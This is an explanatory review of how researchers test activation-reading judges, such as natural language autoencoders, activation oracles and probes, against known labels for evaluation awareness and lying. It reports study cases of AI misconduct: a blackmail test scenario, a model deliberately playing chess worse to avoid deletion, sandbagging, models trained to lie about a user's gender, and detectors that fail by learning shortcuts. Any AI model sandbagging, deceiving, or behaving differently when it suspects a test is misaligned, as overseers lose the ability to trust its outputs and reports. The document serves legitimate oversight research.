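# Testing explanation-based judges of AI models against known answers

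## What an explanation-based judge is and how a judge is scored

An explanation-based judge uses a language model's activations to decide whether the model is in a particular state. An activation is the long list of numbers that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer of the model. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into English text, and another, the grader, reads that text and decides whether it reports the state. Most recent work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current task is a test. Developers care about it because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in real use, and may never write that it suspects a test.

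In one of Anthropic's simulated safety tests, for example, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. The testers watch whether it blackmails him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

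Nobody can check that reading directly, because the model's belief can't be observed. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, and it could have produced the phrase after picking up only an engineer, an affair and a threat. Asking Opus 4.6 afterwards would change its input and give it a chance to reconsider. Anthropic wrote the scenario as a test, but that doesn't settle the question. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the source of a prompt does not reveal whether the model recognized it as a test. Researchers can instead run the same judge on cases where they have independent grounds for a label (a record of the true state) and count how often the judge's verdicts match the labels.

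### From transcript to verdict

The judge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built works on one transcript at a time. They run the transcript through the target model, the model under study, and pick 50 random tokens from the model's own responses, excluding its calls to software tools. For each token, they save the activation at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, the only layer their verbalizer can read. They sample tokens because the verbalizer writes roughly 500 tokens about each activation, and they consider full coverage impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

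Each activation then goes to the verbalizer inside a fixed prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the software replaces that token's usual vector with a rescaled copy of the activation. The verbalizer continues the prompt with four or five snippets of description.

The grader assesses each explanation separately. The hard part is distinguishing explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the format or subject of the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, because GPQA is a benchmark of science questions, but they do not count "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

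A rule then turns the 50 gradings into one verdict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flag the transcript if any single explanation is graded positive. This makes the judge sensitive to a suspicion that appears at only a few tokens, but it also multiplies small errors. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of innocent explanations positive, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The real error rate must be much lower, since the judge flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, but the arithmetic shows why 97% agreement on explanations is weak evidence of accuracy on transcripts. The rule also means that a judge reading 200 tokens and one reading 50 will give different rates on the same data. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and use the resulting percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the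 model believes anything.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

The verbalizer in this chain comes from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is English text. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor, takes only z as input and produces an estimate ĥ of h. Both models start as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study and adds a simple learned transformation at the end.

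Training reduces the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The term h̄ is the mean activation. A system that always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If returning the mean gave an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the NLA's FVE would be 0.70.

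A plain copy of the target model has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main phase, the verbalizer writes several explanations per activation, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation best. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

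The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while FVE kept rising. The readable style therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty. Some of the content may come from them too, since the summaries are one Claude model's guesses about what another model would be computing.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, state the objection in general form. The loss rewards text that identifies an activation, and false text can do that. For example, an explanation might describe a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the vocabulary is enough to locate the activation, one could delete the clause about softening bad news, or replace it with a similarly worded but false account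 of the state's purpose, and the reconstruction would be about as good.

NLA training can also fail to reward true sentences, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive from the loss in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The training scales activations to length 1, so the squared distance between a unit vector h and a unit-length guess u is 2 − 2h·u. Averaged over all the activations that fit a given explanation, the lowest achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of those activations. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, an explanation that correctly rules out north and south leaves two opposite directions. Their mean is zero, so the lowest achievable error is 2, the same as with no explanation.

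*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how far real NLAs exploit this freedom. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in the explanations of a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, and this usually changed the reconstruction very little. The reconstruction also held up when the explanations were paraphrased, but it failed when their content words were masked, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the general gist. In a small synthetic setting, where the true content of every activation was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording.

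The evidence from the Claude NLAs is milder. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see little sign of a private code there. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the loss has some connection to truth. But that trend was noisy, and it covers only claims about the input text, which a reader can check anyway. A judge of evaluation awareness relies on claims about the model's reasoning, which *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, says are harder to verify. More training does not seem to fix the problem either. Confabulation, the production of false or baseless claims, stayed flat in the Claude runs and rose along with FVE when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models.

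### Activation oracles, probes and the Jacobian Lens

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains one on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the target model received, such as what tone the assistant should take. Others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the point where an activation arose. This task needs no human labels and works on any text. The activations come from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. Near the start of the oracle's network, the software scales the activation v to the size of the oracle's own activation a at the placeholder's position, then adds the two instead of replacing the placeholder: a′ = a + ‖a‖ · v/‖v‖.

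An oracle used as a judge lets the researcher ask about the state directly, while an NLA's free description may not mention it. However, the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten points, and Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses with no expression of doubt. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli (2026) tested four oracles on recovering a secret word and found that asking for a confidence number did not help, while scoring each candidate answer directly worked best. Donnelly and colleagues score evaluation awareness in a similar way, without a grader. They ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compare the strengths of the two answers.

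Researchers often compare explanation-based judges with two simpler methods. A linear probe is a direction in activation space that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce a real user. It scores a new activation by its position along that direction, and it can't invent details because it writes no text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian Lens, which estimates how an activation at a given layer would change the words the model produces now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. It outputs a ranked list of single tokens, perhaps with "fake" or "fictional" near the top, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express.

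### Scoring verdicts against labels

Once every transcript has a verdict and a label, four counts describe the judge's performance. In an invented example, a researcher has 200 transcripts, and the labels mark the target model as aware of the test in 40 of them.

| | Label: aware | Label: not aware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 144 | 154 |
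| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of aware cases that the judge flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of unaware cases that it does not flag, here 144 of 160, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 of 46, or 65%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are aware, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Overall accuracy is 87%, only 7 points higher than a judge would score by never flagging anything.

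Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same judge is run on 1,000 transcripts of which only 20 are aware, it will flag 15 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so about 13% of its flags will be correct. Precision measured on a test set with many aware cases therefore does not carry over to ordinary traffic, where they may be rare. Small samples add further uncertainty. With 40 aware cases, a measured sensitivity of 75% is compatible with a true value from about 60% to 86%.

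All these figures depend on the judge's threshold. To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen aware case scores higher than a randomly chosen unaware one, with ties counting half. For an explanation-based judge, the score could be the number of positive explanations out of 50. If two aware transcripts score 5 and 1, and three unaware ones score 0, 0 and 2, the aware transcript scores higher in five of the six aware-unaware pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Even when the AUC is high, researchers still have to find a workable threshold.

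### Locating an error in the chain

Counts of right and wrong verdicts do not show why a judge missed a case. The activation may lack the information, the verbalizer may omit it, or the grader may misread the verbalizer's report. Each possible cause needs its own check.

Whether an activation contains the information depends on the layer and token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. An NLA just before the midpoint of the network produced terms for this motive, but NLAs at two-thirds depth did not. If a probe recovers the state on new examples, the information is present, but a failed probe does not rule it out, because the information may be in a form that a single direction cannot capture. Dingeto calls content missing from the activation a "storage gap" and attributes most of the missing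 specifics in the Qwen explanations to it.

In the same terminology, a "readout gap" is content that is present in the activation but missing from the verbalizer's output. In one of Dingeto's synthetic scenarios, probes recovered certain facts 55–72% of the time, while the verbalizer's output gave them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Improving the grader would not have recovered the missing facts.

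Hand-grading tests the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 97% agreement between people and the grader on what the explanations meant, but this doesn't show that the explanations were right. The check also requires that the grader see only the explanation, since a grader with access to the transcript could find the right answer there. Lek and colleagues impose this rule on the judge that measures how useful their explanations are.

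A verdict can also be correct when the explanation behind it is faulty. In the blackmail case, the activation might encode only that the story is contrived, and the verbalizer might add the inference that someone is testing the model. The verdict would then be right whenever contrived stories and awareness of being tested occur together. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to the existing evidence on evaluation awareness. They argue that a state that tracked a prompt's artificiality or a benchmark's formatting would rise and fall in the same experiments as a belief about being tested. A judge's score can therefore count as evidence about the model's belief only if the labels distinguish information about the prompt from information about the model's view of it.

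## Where the known answer comes from

In experiments on evaluation awareness, a label can record the setting, the content of the input, the model's behaviour, or the model's belief. Researchers often use one of these as a stand-in for another, but a judge that matches one kind of label well may match another badly.

| What the label records | Example | How the researcher knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The prompt comes from a benchmark | From the source of the prompt |
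| Content | The prompt has four lettered answer options | By reading the prompt |
| Behaviour | The model writes that it suspects a test | By reading the output |
| Belief | The model takes the prompt for a test | Only by inference |

If a student pastes a multiple-choice question from an old exam into a chatbot, nobody is testing the model, but the question looks like a benchmark item and the model may classify it as one. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a linear probe to real users' prompts, and maths questions that resembled benchmark problems scored as test-like. Donnelly and colleagues point out that users also run tests of their own by trying jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) on public chatbots, so a dataset of "deployment" prompts contains some tests. And if a model classifies a benchmark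 item as an ordinary request, the dataset will still label it an evaluation.

Labels for behaviour and belief can move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with the earlier Opus 4.5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The unprompted remarks suggest that awareness of being tested fell while the later answers suggest that it rose, and neither measure establishes what Opus 4.6 believed while it was working.

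Content labels are the easiest to get right, but they provide little evidence about what the model believes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes "text inversion" as the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language, meaning that the verbalizer can answer by rewriting the text the model is processing. A verbalizer that does this deserves a good score on the label "the prompt contains a blackmail threat", but it will score just as well on "this is a test" if every test in the dataset contains a threat.

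### Making labels by construction, instruction and training

The most common method is to choose or write the input so that the researcher knows some fact about it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses English essays whose writers have one of nine native languages. The right answer is known from the essay collection, but this doesn't establish whether the target model registered the writer's native language, or whether it would state the language if asked. To check the second possibility, the experimenters asked the target model, Qwen3-8B, for the writer's native language in 32 phrasings, giving it either the essay or the NLA's explanations of a few activations from the essay.

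For evaluation awareness, the corresponding method treats benchmark prompts as evaluation and real users' prompts as deployment, so the known answer covers only the setting a prompt comes from. Researchers can also edit a test to make it more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that the effect of such edits on NLA readings shows that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment.

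Explicit instruction goes further by telling the model what situation it is in. The experimenter then knows what the model has read, but the model may not believe it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, studied how Google's Gemini models respond to such prompts. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and they suspect that the prompt had changed its belief. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Gemini also readily dropped personas from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, and almost always returned to its own identity after "You can stop roleplaying now". When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

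So the same kind of instruction can change a belief, start a piece of fiction, or reveal the test. Explanation-based judges have a further problem, because if the aware cases contain the sentence "you are being evaluated" and the unaware cases don't, the verbalizer can answer correctly just by repeating that sentence.

Training can instill a state that doesn't appear in the prompt, but a trained response isn't necessarily a belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use this example in *Did you lie?* to explain why they distrust the labels in earlier lie-detection work. They surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms (models trained to have a known property) and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they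 were supposed to be lying about.

They then trained 13 model organisms of their own. To check the beliefs, they discarded training transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they gave some of the models new tasks where the belief would matter indirectly. One model had learned to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "je suis allée". Across such tasks, the version built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender 78% of the time, and the version built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time. An older organism that other researchers had trained to believe in a female user assumed a male user in 23% of cases.

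Even this check is partly circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so the experimenter can only confirm lies that some method already catches. The choice of method then favours judges that use the same evidence. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 on the trained organisms, while the other three detectors had median scores between 0.50 and 0.65. The researchers attribute part of that gap to having used the written reasoning to select the cases. Labels from one activation-reading method would likewise be a poor test of another. Donnelly and colleagues got a label for every prompt by training a model to print a marker when it recognizes a test, though this too is a trained behaviour.

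Written reasoning causes a different problem when researchers use it as the only label. A clear statement such as "this must be a test" makes a good positive case, but Smith and colleagues warn, in the context of deception, that a model that says nothing is then labeled innocent. Suppose a model recognizes 30 of 100 prompts as tests but says so for only 10. A perfect judge would flag all 30, but scoring it against the written statements would count 20 of those as false alarms, giving it a precision of 33%. A judge that only detected talk of testing would score higher.

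### Asking in a separate conversation

The remaining method is to ask the model what it believes in one conversation and use the answer to label its behaviour in another. The largest recent example, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 kinds of situation, looking for cases where a model said something it knew was false.

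The researchers first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief, then asked it again under pressure. In one chess puzzle, for example, a model found the winning move when the system prompt described it as a strong player. When the system prompt instead said the model would be deleted if its rating rose above 1200, it chose a worse move and confirmed the choice when challenged. A response that contradicted the recorded belief in this way became a candidate lie. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with complete ground-truth information about each case and removed the doubtful ones.

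This last check changed about 25% of the labels. The changes were concentrated in sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer to suit the user, and in "self-sycophancy", where it judges a message differently because the prompt presents the message as its own. 46% of the self-sycophancy labels were unstable. This is partly due to chance, because adding a hint to a prompt sometimes flips a model's answer in either direction, and the original rule counted every flip towards the hinted view as a lie.

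The corrected labels are probably better, but the evidence for them is limited. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 100% of the sycophancy cases, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the games, with no more than ten cases in each category. Ten agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. GPT-5 was also instructed to judge by content and not to infer intent, so the final label records a conflict between the model's statement and the available evidence, which is closer to the model's behaviour than to its beliefs.

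Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that a change of context may change what a model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson might hold different beliefs while in that role, in which case its denial of a product recall wouldn't be a lie and the label would be wrong. A detector trained on such labels could learn to detect the change of context. They offer this as one of three explanations for their main result, which is that detectors fine-tuned on half of the lie types improved from an AUC of 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

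The method suits beliefs that stay fairly stable from one conversation to the next, such as the best move in a chess position. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less stable because it depends on the prompt that raises it. It is also hard to ask about neutrally because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, the question "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test.

### How label errors change the score

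Suppose a judge is right in a share *a* of cases and the labels are wrong, at random, in a share *e*. With only two possible answers, the verdict matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the judge is right 80% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is 72% + 2%, or 74%. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is 65%, and even a perfect judge would score only 75%.

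A researcher who knows *e* can work backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

In practice, *e* is an estimate. If careful rechecking of 100 labels turns up 10 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. A measured accuracy of 74% would correspond to a true accuracy between about 77% and 87%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 74%.

Label errors are often more common in one class than in the other. Cooney and colleagues found a possible example in an existing dataset of lies, where models answered questions about dangerous science after the user claimed to be building a bioweapon. A checking model disagreed with 13% of the labels on "honest" answers and 34% of those on "lying" answers. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 87%. The researchers don't know how much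 this affected published results. In the same dataset, Smith and colleagues found that one model gave the wrong letter, as the label requires, but then told the user it had done so deliberately, which makes it unclear whether it was trying to deceive the user.

A more general equation covers unequal errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it for any imperfect labeller:

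p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of positive cases, p is the share that the labeller marks positive, and q₁ and q₀ are the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The accuracy formula is the special case in which q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − e and "positive" means that the judge was right. Rare states lower a labeller's precision just as they lower a judge's. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand is truly positive, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the labeller's positives wrong. A researcher who searches ordinary traffic for naturally occurring awareness could easily collect positive cases with a similar share of errors.

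All this assumes that the labels and the judge make their mistakes independently. Suppose again that the judge is right 80% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong. If every wrong label falls on a case that the judge also gets wrong, the two agree in 90% of cases. If every wrong label falls on a case the judge gets right, they agree in 70%. Shared mistakes are the more worrying possibility, because the labeller and the grader are often both language models and may both treat an artificial-sounding prompt as proof of awareness. The measured accuracy would then be too high, and the correction above would push it higher still.

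### Controls against shortcuts

Correct labels are not enough if something else differs between the two classes. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, gives an example from research on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. They trained probes on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize text) to separate deceptive from honest answers. When the answers came from a mixture of models, the detector caught 89% of the sandbagging. When both classes came from the same model, it caught 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%).

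The detector had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. It could also separate one model's honest answers from another's, where there was no deception to find. The same researchers found a similar flaw in monitoring by a trusted model. Its suspicion ratings tended to track whether an answer was wrong (absolute correlation of 0.66), and wrong answers aren't always sandbagging.

This detector read the models' output, not explanations or activations, so its collapse doesn't show that an explanation-based judge would fail in the same way. But a test of such a judge could easily repeat the design error. If all the aware cases come from a fine-tuned model and all the unaware ones from the original, anything that fine-tuning changed in the activations could change the verbalizer's wording. A safer design takes both classes from one model. Cooney and colleagues did this with the model that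 hid its belief about the user's gender. They asked it 78 questions about gender, on which it would lie, and 80 similar questions about things like the user's age or hair colour, on which it had nothing to hide.

The prompts need to match as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same task in an evaluation framing and a deployment framing. The two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, and none of the prompts comes from the four datasets later used to test the probe.

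Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that without such matching, a probe meant to detect evaluations can detect their format instead. The usual comparison is between benchmark questions and casual user messages, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: user requests rewritten in a benchmark format, and conversational prompts from a dialogue-reasoning test. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the usual comparison flagged 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations and none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

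When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations, it flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and all of the conversational test prompts. This is a large improvement, but the training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so the probe may have learned to tell the collections apart. The labels also still describe the setting, so we can't use them to determine whether Llama thought anyone was testing it.

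Small errors in preparing the data can also distort results. Some of the rewritten requests accidentally included answers, and until Devbunova removed them, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, which understated the format effect. The benchmark questions were also longer than the users' messages (a median of 248 characters against 113) until Devbunova selected messages with a similar spread of lengths.

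Simple baselines can expose shortcuts that matching has missed. Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe's AUC of 0.816 with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.682 for a probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no". In one benchmark that Donnelly and colleagues used, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted their model's marker with an AUC of 0.973. A judge's score of 0.95 there would not show that it had detected anything beyond the first word.

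### Choosing settings, blinding and counting negatives

An experimenter who tries many settings and reports the best will overstate the judge's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues had 480 probes to choose from, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. They picked the best layer for each dataset by its AUC on one test set, and the 0.816 is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the same set. They also chose their threshold on that set but kept it fixed for other datasets, which is sounder. An explanation-based judge has even more settings to tune, including the tokens, the grader's instructions and the number of positive explanations needed to trigger a flag.

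The data used to set the threshold must also go through the same steps as the test data. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They found that the released code set the threshold using scores for single tokens, although the probe's verdicts used averages over whole responses. With the threshold set on averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on one dataset, down from 96%. The equivalent mistake for an explanation-based judge would be to set a false-alarm rate per explanation and report it per transcript.

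Blinding has to cover the people who make the labels as well as the grader. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict draws labellers towards agreeing with it, so their labels make the judge look better than it is.

For one catalogue, the same study had only three negative cases (labels for items that were not in the catalogue), and therefore almost no information about the judge's specificity. When the experimenters corrected four rates for the judge's errors, three came out below zero. As a rough guide, if a judge raises no false alarms in *n* negative cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/*n*. With 50 cases that limit is 6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

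The negatives should include hard cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trying to defeat the detectors trained behaviours into models that made probes raise false alarms. For evaluation awareness, good candidates are exam questions from real students, contrived stories that users want help writing, and requests to design a benchmark. These look or sound like tests but give the model little reason to think it is being tested.

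### A protocol for a labelled test

1. Write down what the label records and what a high score would show. If the claim concerns belief, name the evidence for the belief and check that the judge doesn't rely on the same evidence.
2. Write each task in four versions, crossing test or real use with benchmark or conversational format. Match length, topic and difficulty, and look for stray answers and telltale opening words.
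3. Run every version on the same target model with the same settings. Add a comparison between two groups that should not differ in the state, where the judge should perform at chance.
4. Divide the tasks into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all versions of a task together. Choose the layer, tokens, grader instructions and threshold on the tuning set, and then freeze them.
5. Have two people independently recheck at least 100 randomly chosen labels without seeing the judge's verdicts. Estimate the error rate separately for positive and negative labels, and keep ambiguous cases as a third group.
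6. Remove condition names from the files, shuffle the explanations and give the grader nothing else.
7. Score simple baselines on the test set, including prompt length, the opening word and a text judge that reads only the transcript.
8. Report all four counts with confidence intervals, and the flag rate for each version of the tasks. Give the accuracy as measured first, then the range that the estimated label error allows.

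## Tests with a known word, fact or hint

Labels are most reliable when experimenters put an item into a model's training or prompt and then check whether an explanation mentions it. The item may be a secret word, a fact about a fictional person, or someone else's opinion. The label records only that the item is there, so nobody has to infer what the model believes. Experimenters still can't be sure how the item got into the explanation, because the verbalizer may have recovered it from the target model's computation, copied it from the text, or guessed it from the question.

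### Secret words and hidden properties

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built in 2025. For a word-guessing game called Taboo, 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT each learned to give hints about one word, such as "moon" or "gold", without writing it. Other copies of Gemma learned to answer as if every user had the same gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The third kind, built on Llama-3.3-70B, received an extra instruction in base64 (a standard way of encoding data as plain characters) and followed it without revealing it.

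The researchers asked each model for its secret and got a harmless reply. They then gave the oracle activations from the exchange and one direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracles had learned only from activations of the original models, so these secrets were new to them. The researchers compared the results with the scores that Cywiński and colleagues had reported for other methods.

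On Taboo, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the earlier method. It scored 97% on gender. The best method that doesn't use activations has the model itself continue a user message that begins with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat that method on two of the three tasks.

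Some of these scores are more informative than others. The Taboo word isn't in the prompt, so the oracle can't have copied it, and a guesser who knew all 20 words would be right only 5% of the time. On gender, a guesser would be right half the time. Every prompt to a given model also has the same correct answer, so many correct answers may come from only a few independent cases. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, and base64 is easy to decode, so a text judge with a decoder might do very well.

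These tests also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in them had a secret. The oracles often guess without expressing doubt, so they might name a secret word for a model that has none. A judge of evaluation awareness has to do well when there is nothing to find, because most ordinary transcripts contain no suspicion of a test.

The results also depended on which activations the oracle received. For Taboo, a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn worked better than activations from the whole exchange, while the whole exchange worked better for the encoded instruction. On all three tasks, activations from halfway through the network gave better results than those from three-quarters of the way through. The researchers could compare these options because they knew the secrets, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no scores to guide the choice.

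Li and colleagues designed a further test in 2025, using facts about fictional people, to rule out text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt it with 100 invented people, each with a country and five favourite things, such as a food and a sport. They shuffled these facts between people so that they could not be guessed from a name. "Ahmed Hassan" might come from Italy and like cricket. They trained target models on 500 short texts about each person, then showed the models only "My name is Ahmed Hassan" and asked the oracle about him.

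Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low for facts the target models were definitely trained on, but the target models were themselves inconsistent. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. A label that records what a model was trained on doesn't guarantee that the fact is in its activations when it processes a name, so the 14% could reflect a weak oracle or activations that mostly lack the answer.

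### When to trust an oracle's answer

An auditor whose oracle is right one time in five needs to know which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studies this with the Taboo game. With 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target model and three wordings of the question, each method produced 6,000 answers on each of four oracles. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

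To estimate confidence, they asked the oracle the same question 20 times with some randomness in its output. The most common word became the answer, and its share of the 20 outputs became the confidence. For example, if 15 of the 20 outputs are "blue", the answer is "blue" with 75% confidence. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and took the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

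They also scored the 20 candidate words directly and took the likeliest, a method called forced choice.

| Oracle | Depth of activations | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Calibration error of agreement | AUC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 41% | 65% | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75% | 23% | 53% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 22% | 59% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
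| Gemma-3-27B | 75% | 43% | 55% | 0.13 | 0.89 |

The AUC here compares correct answers with wrong ones. Agreement among samples helps identify correct answers, but only moderately on Gemma-2-9B. Its usefulness also depends on the sampling temperature. The table uses the ordinary setting of 1.0. At 0.3, where the outputs hardly vary, the calibration error rose to between 0.33 and 0.61, because the oracle repeated its wrong answers too. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature for the rest.

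Under forced choice, the more confident half of the answers was right at least nine times in ten on every oracle. This method requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor searching for an unknown goal doesn't have. A judge of evaluation awareness can use it by comparing "evaluation" with "deployment". However, forced choice always returns one of its candidates, even if the activation contains nothing relevant, and the Taboo test had no such cases.

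The gap between free text and forced choice also shows that the oracles had more information than they wrote down. Of the wrong free-text answers, 98–100% contained none of the 20 secret words. They were either blank or something like "secret", "password" or "yes". In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice found the right word. Because of this readout gap, an oracle's failure to mention a state is weak evidence that the state is absent.

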